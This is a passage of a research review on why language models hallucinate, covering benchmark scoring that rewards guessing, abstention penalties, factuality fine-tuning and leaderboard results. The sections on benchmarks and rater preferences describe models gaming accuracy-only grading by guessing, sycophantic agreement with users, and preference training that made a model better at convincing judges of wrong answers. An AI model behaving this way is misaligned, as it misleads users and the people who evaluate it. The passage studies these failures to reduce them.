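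Another method, DoLa, compares the model's predictions at an intermediate layer with those at the output, and favours tokens whose probability rose between the two. This should help against a token such as "London" if it scores highly at every layer because it is common. But Ruscio and Thompson's results suggest that removing the advantage of common tokens fixes few recall errors. DoLa could even worsen some failures where the right answer is readable inside the model. If the right token scores highly in the middle layers and then drops, subtracting its earlier score penalises it. Danny Halawi and colleagues reported in 2024 that late layers can override correct intermediate predictions, so this is plausible. Ruscio and Thompson tested neither method, so these are only predictions from their account.

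Gekhman and colleagues tested a repair that responds to each question separately. They drew 1,000 answers per question and let the probe choose the best one, which raised average accuracy from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%. When they added the right answer to the list wherever the model had failed to produce it, accuracy rose to 32.0%. That extra gain isn't available in practice, because the probe can only choose from answers the model has written.

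The probe also missed many right answers among the 1,000 attempts. A perfect judge choosing from the same attempts would have scored 44.3%. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of these right answers were lucky guesses, in which case the model would have no internal sign that they were correct for the probe to detect.

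## Does later training make models more accurate or only more convincing?

Most tests of language models give a lucky guess full marks. Developers use these tests to compare versions of a model and have a reason to keep whichever scores higher. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why hallucinations survive post-training, which could otherwise remove many of the falsehoods that next-token prediction produces.

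### Why guessing pays

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a 20% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.2 on average and abstaining scores 0. Guessing would still score higher on average at 1%. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this kind of grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

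"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. On SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, a model that declines to attempt a repair gets the same score as one that submits a broken repair. The exception was WildBench, where a grading model scores replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a fair reply that contains hallucinations can get 5 or 6, but one that doesn't help the user gets only 3 or 4, so a made-up answer could still score higher than "I don't know".

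Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence threshold, t, to each question. The question would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its average score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t.

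| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score, 20% chance | Average score, 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7.0 | −1.0 |

The 2025 paper's formula gives a penalty of 3 at a threshold of 0.75, although the paper mistakenly lists it as 2. With a penalty of 3, the guess that earned 0.2 points under ordinary grading now loses 2.2 on average, so the model should abstain.

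Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and the American SAT and several Indian entrance exams have used them. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. If the penalty is hidden, a model has no basis for choosing whether to guess, and a cautious model will score better than one that guesses under some penalties and worse under others.

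### Fewer errors without more knowledge

The peer-reviewed version of the argument compares two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues asked the questions in their ordinary form, then again with a note that only right answers would receive credit, so the model should guess if unsure.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
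| o4-mini, no instruction | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no instruction | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When the models didn't have to guess, GPT-5-mini made about a quarter as many errors as o4-mini, yet an accuracy leaderboard would have ranked it second. When both had to guess, their results were almost the same. GPT-5-mini therefore seems to have known only slightly more than o4-mini, and nearly all of its advantage came from declining to answer.

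The model did choose well which questions to decline. When told to guess, it answered about another 62% of the questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by less than 6 points. Assuming its other answers stayed the same, fewer than one in ten of these extra guesses were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction. This is good evidence that the model had some usable signal of its own uncertainty. But 57% of the answers it chose to give were still wrong, so the signal was far from sufficient.

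### Do models follow a stated rule?

Kalai and colleagues then tested four frontier models with a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answers each question twice, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they don't, it abstains. These percentages, worked out from the published scores, are for questions with no stated penalty:

| Model | Right / wrong / declined, one answer | Right / wrong / declined, with the check |
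|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 61 / 9 / 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 42 / 14 / 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 36 / 15 / 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 34 / 20 / 46 |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but it also lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 points. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score, whatever the penalty. But at a penalty of zero, the researchers used a different check, which picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. So the results differ partly because the researchers changed the method to suit the rule, which is possible only when the rule is known.

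Stating a penalty of 1 also helped by itself. Grok 4's average score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18, and the models generally abstained more as the stated penalty increased. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. A model may respond to a warning about errors by becoming more cautious overall, without comparing its confidence to the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a paper on stated scoring rules in open models, draws the same distinction.

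### Who has changed the scoring?

Some evaluators now penalise errors. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The company later added a test of whether models can recall facts without guessing to its main index, so guessing can now lower a model's place in a prominent ranking. According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses the same scoring. In the published guidelines for its models, OpenAI ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but assigns no scores.

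A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer encourages a model to answer whenever it is more than 50% confident. That threshold is reasonable for a quiz but far too low for a question about a lift's weight limit. Kalai and colleagues accept that the right penalty depends on the use, so they would test each model at several penalties. They also accept that users rarely state a threshold, so a test with an ordinary question is closer to real use. Sorting answers into right, wrong and abstained also leaves out useful partial answers, such as "some time in autumn" for a birthday.

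The causal claim is harder to assess. Kalai and colleagues say that developers effectively optimise benchmark scores when they choose data, designs and training methods. This is plausible, and three of them worked at OpenAI, so they were well placed to know. But their experiment shows only which scoring rule would favour a particular method. They didn't train the same model under two scoring rules and compare how often it hallucinated. GPT-5-mini is also some evidence against the strongest form of the claim, because OpenAI released it even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than the earlier o4-mini.

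### What raters reward

Preference training adds to the pressure from benchmarks. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer confident, detailed or agreeable answers, the language model will learn to write them.

Two studies suggest that people sometimes reward a convincing answer even when it is wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) analysed existing comparisons of answers and found that people were more likely to prefer one that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincing answer that agreed with the user to a correct one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) had people judge a model's answers to programming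 problems and to questions about long passages, before and after the model's preference training. The judges usually had 3 to 10 minutes for each answer. Training made the model better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the passages and 18.3% on the programs.

Wen and colleagues' result is the most direct evidence that training can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. The time limit probably contributed, since judges with an hour for each answer would have caught more mistakes. Most users are in a hurry too, so the result is still realistic. The models in both studies are now old, and developers have since changed how they collect and check ratings, so the size of the effect could be quite different today.

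Replacing people with a grading model doesn't remove the problem. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that grading models sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics. Mohsin and colleagues argue that if a reward model rewards length and confidence more than accuracy, training against it will push a language model towards detailed fabrications. This is true almost by definition, but it doesn't establish how strongly real reward models favour length and confidence, which determines how much the problem matters in practice.

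Kalai and colleagues note that preference training can also reduce common misconceptions, which is compatible with Wen and colleagues' finding. A rater can recognise that the moon landing was not a hoax, but may not know when an obscure composer was born. We might therefore expect preference training to correct the falsehoods that raters can check and make the others more persuasive. Sycophancy is harder to fix this way, because a rater who shares the mistake won't notice it. Ying and colleagues found that representations of truth and sycophancy moved apart after post-training, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish a cause.

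### Does post-training damage calibration?

GPT-4 became less calibrated after reinforcement learning, but losing the kind of calibration used in the pre-training bound can be an improvement. Kalai and colleagues say that a model trained not to hallucinate *should* be poorly calibrated in that sense, so GPT-4's loss is not necessarily further evidence of harm.

This doesn't justify GPT-4's loss of calibration, because OpenAI measured it on multiple-choice questions. A model can abstain more often without distorting the probabilities it gives to options A to D, so the change in those probabilities probably did make GPT-4's confidence less informative.

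Stated confidence can be misleading as well. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, scores models on the gap between their stated confidence and their accuracy. In mid-2025, every reported model was right less than 30% of the time, and most had calibration errors above 70%. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could hallucinate and still have a calibration error of zero if it gave only false answers and attached 0% confidence to each. They prefer to measure behavioural calibration, which a model has if, at each stated threshold, it answers when its chance of being right is above the threshold and abstains otherwise. By that standard, the four frontier models were clearly overconfident.

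### Why training on true facts can backfire

An obvious remedy is to train the model further on accurate text. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) varied how many of the training examples contained facts the model didn't already know. The model learned those examples more slowly than familiar ones. According to Kalai and colleagues, the study found that training on new information could reduce hallucinations at first but increased them later.

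One likely explanation is that the examples teach a habit as well as a fact. If training rewards a model for naming the birthplace of someone it has no stored information about, it may learn to name birthplaces for other such people. Zucchet and colleagues' small model also made confident errors about people who were not in its training data.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested the opposite approach, which is to train a model only on claims that it already seems to believe. The researchers used three post-trained models with about 7 billion parameters (from the Mistral, Llama 2 and Gemma families) and asked for biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. For the training text, they used either Wikipedia articles or the model's own answers, split into single claims. They then filtered the claims in one of two ways:

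- The external filter kept a claim if a separate model judged that the Wikipedia article supported it.
- The internal filter kept a claim if a linear probe on the model's hidden states predicted that it was true.

They trained the model on the surviving claims, merged back into prose, and replaced the answer with a refusal if nothing survived. They also kept the same number of claims in each version of a training example, so that no method could win just by producing shorter text. These are the results for Mistral 7B's biographies of people who weren't in the training set:

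| Training text | Claims supported | Claims per biography | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Wikipedia, internal filter | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| Own answers, claims kept at random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Own answers, external filter | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Own answers, internal filter | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

Training on what the model seemed to believe worked better than training on what Wikipedia supported, even though the former contained more errors. The internal filter on the model's own answers gave the highest accuracy for all three models and all three subjects, although its lead for Llama 2's plot summaries was only 0.1 points. Training on Wikipedia text reduced the share of supported claims in those summaries from 47.4% to 25.8%, which fits the 2024 warning about unfamiliar facts.

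About half of Mistral's improvement needed no information about truth. Keeping claims at random raised the share of supported claims from 29.6% to 53.4%, presumably because shorter biographies leave out the details that a model is most likely to invent. The probe may also have favoured safer wording. The claims that only the probe accepted tended to be shorter and less detailed, and a claim like "She was a politician" is much harder to get wrong than the dates of her three terms in office.

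The gain in accuracy also came with a loss of information. The original Mistral wrote about 19 supported claims per biography (29.6% of 63.1) and 44 unsupported ones. After the best training, it wrote about 8 supported claims and fewer than 3 unsupported ones, and it refused to write 29% of the biographies. This is a better result for most purposes, but the reader gets fewer than half as many true facts. The limit on training length caused some of this loss, so the method might lose less information without that limit.

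The results are encouraging for probes. The internal filter was trained on one set of people and was also useful on another, and models trained on one subject became more accurate on others. For a Mistral model trained on plot summaries, 68.6% of biographical claims were supported, although the model refused 44.5% of the requests. However, the tests covered only small models. The probes were also trained on labels made by the external filter, so calling their output the model's "beliefs" is an interpretation.

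### Trading detail for accuracy on request

If making answers more accurate makes them less detailed, users might want to choose the balance themselves. *Factuality on Demand* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained Mistral 7B to accept an accuracy target, such as 90% of the facts in a biography being correct.

To make the training examples, the researchers had the model write an ordinary biography and used GPT-4 to split it into separate facts. They asked Mistral whether each fact was true and used the probability it gave to the word "True" as the confidence for that fact. They then removed the facts with the lowest confidence, one at a time, until the share of remaining facts that agreed with Wikipedia reached a target, and had GPT-4 join those facts into a paragraph. Repeating this for targets from 10% to 100% gave 3,302 training examples about 450 people. They tested the trained model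 on biographies of 183 other people.

| Share of outputs that met the target | 80% correct | 90% correct | 100% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target in the prompt | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Target in the prompt, no training | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Target in the prompt, after training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Asking the untrained model to be more accurate did not make it more accurate. After training, almost a quarter of the biographies written to the strictest target contained no errors, up from none. Gong and colleagues also report that the trained model generally gave slightly more information than the untrained one at the same level of accuracy.

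In the last row of the table, a user who asks for a biography that is 100% correct gets one only 23.6% of the time. Such a biography also meets the 90% target, so a user who wanted 90% accuracy would succeed at least that often by asking for 100%, but only 12.6% of the time by asking for 90%. The likely reason is that the model writes shorter biographies when asked for 100%. If each fact has an 80% chance of being right and errors are independent, a biography with two facts is free of errors 64% of the time and one with ten facts only 11% of the time. The model has evidently learned to say less when the target is stricter, but not how much less it needs to say.

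Gong and colleagues suggest that frontier models can't reliably follow such instructions either. But their table covers only Mistral 7B, and the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to stated penalties, though not enough. A newer model might need less training to make this trade well. Gong and colleagues tested only English biographies and say larger models have yet to be tried.

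### Where the models of 2026 stand

When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. All the others gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 13 on a scale from −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, puts Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The top score rose even though the new version leaves out questions that models had largely mastered, a change that lowered most scores.

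Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but not the best score. A model's score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, so we can work out how often the leading models were wrong and how often they gave no full answer. Three models in the table come from earlier Artificial Analysis listings, which used different questions, so only models tested on the same version are directly comparable.

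| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | No full answer | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | before 1.1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | before 1.1 | 61% | 24% | 15% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5 | before 1.1 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |

GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model in its listing but scored only 20 because it almost always answered rather than abstaining. Gemini 4 Carbon got fewer questions right than Fable 5.1 but made less than a quarter as many errors. Which of these two is better depends on how much errors matter for the purpose. Fable 5.1 leads by 9 points when errors carry no penalty, but Gemini leads by 8 with a penalty of 1 per error and by about 43 with a penalty of 3.

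On the earlier questions, Gemini 3 Pro was right 56% of the time and scored no more than 20, so it must have been wrong at least 36% of the time. On the new questions, Gemini 4 Carbon was right about 59% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. The new questions are harder, which probably hides some growth in knowledge, but most of the fall in errors still seems to have come from declining to answer more often. Post-training can evidently teach a model to decline, though we can't tell from these results which part of the training was responsible.

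Published "hallucination rates" need careful reading for the same reason. Artificial Analysis divides a model's wrong answers by all the questions it failed to get right, including those it declined. On this measure Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, while Gemini 4 Carbon has 11% and Fable 5.1 has about 69%. Fable's figure means that when it fails to give the right answer, it usually gives a wrong one instead of abstaining, not that 69% of its answers are false. Despite its low rate, Argon can have answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly, since its overall score is no higher than 46. In an earlier listing by Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate, at 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. A model that small can't store many facts, so it must have declined almost everything it didn't know.

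The company published some of its test questions and kept others private. Across 86 models, average scores on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points, so developers don't seem to have gained much by training on the published ones. Grading can also cause errors in any such test. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that an answer missing from the answer key may still be correct, so a mismatch alone doesn't prove that the model hallucinated.

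These benchmarks measure recall, and a chatbot that can search the web doesn't have to remember a birthday. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations. But when a search finds nothing, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess. Search also doesn't help with mistakes such as miscounting the letters in a word, where the question already contains everything the model needs.
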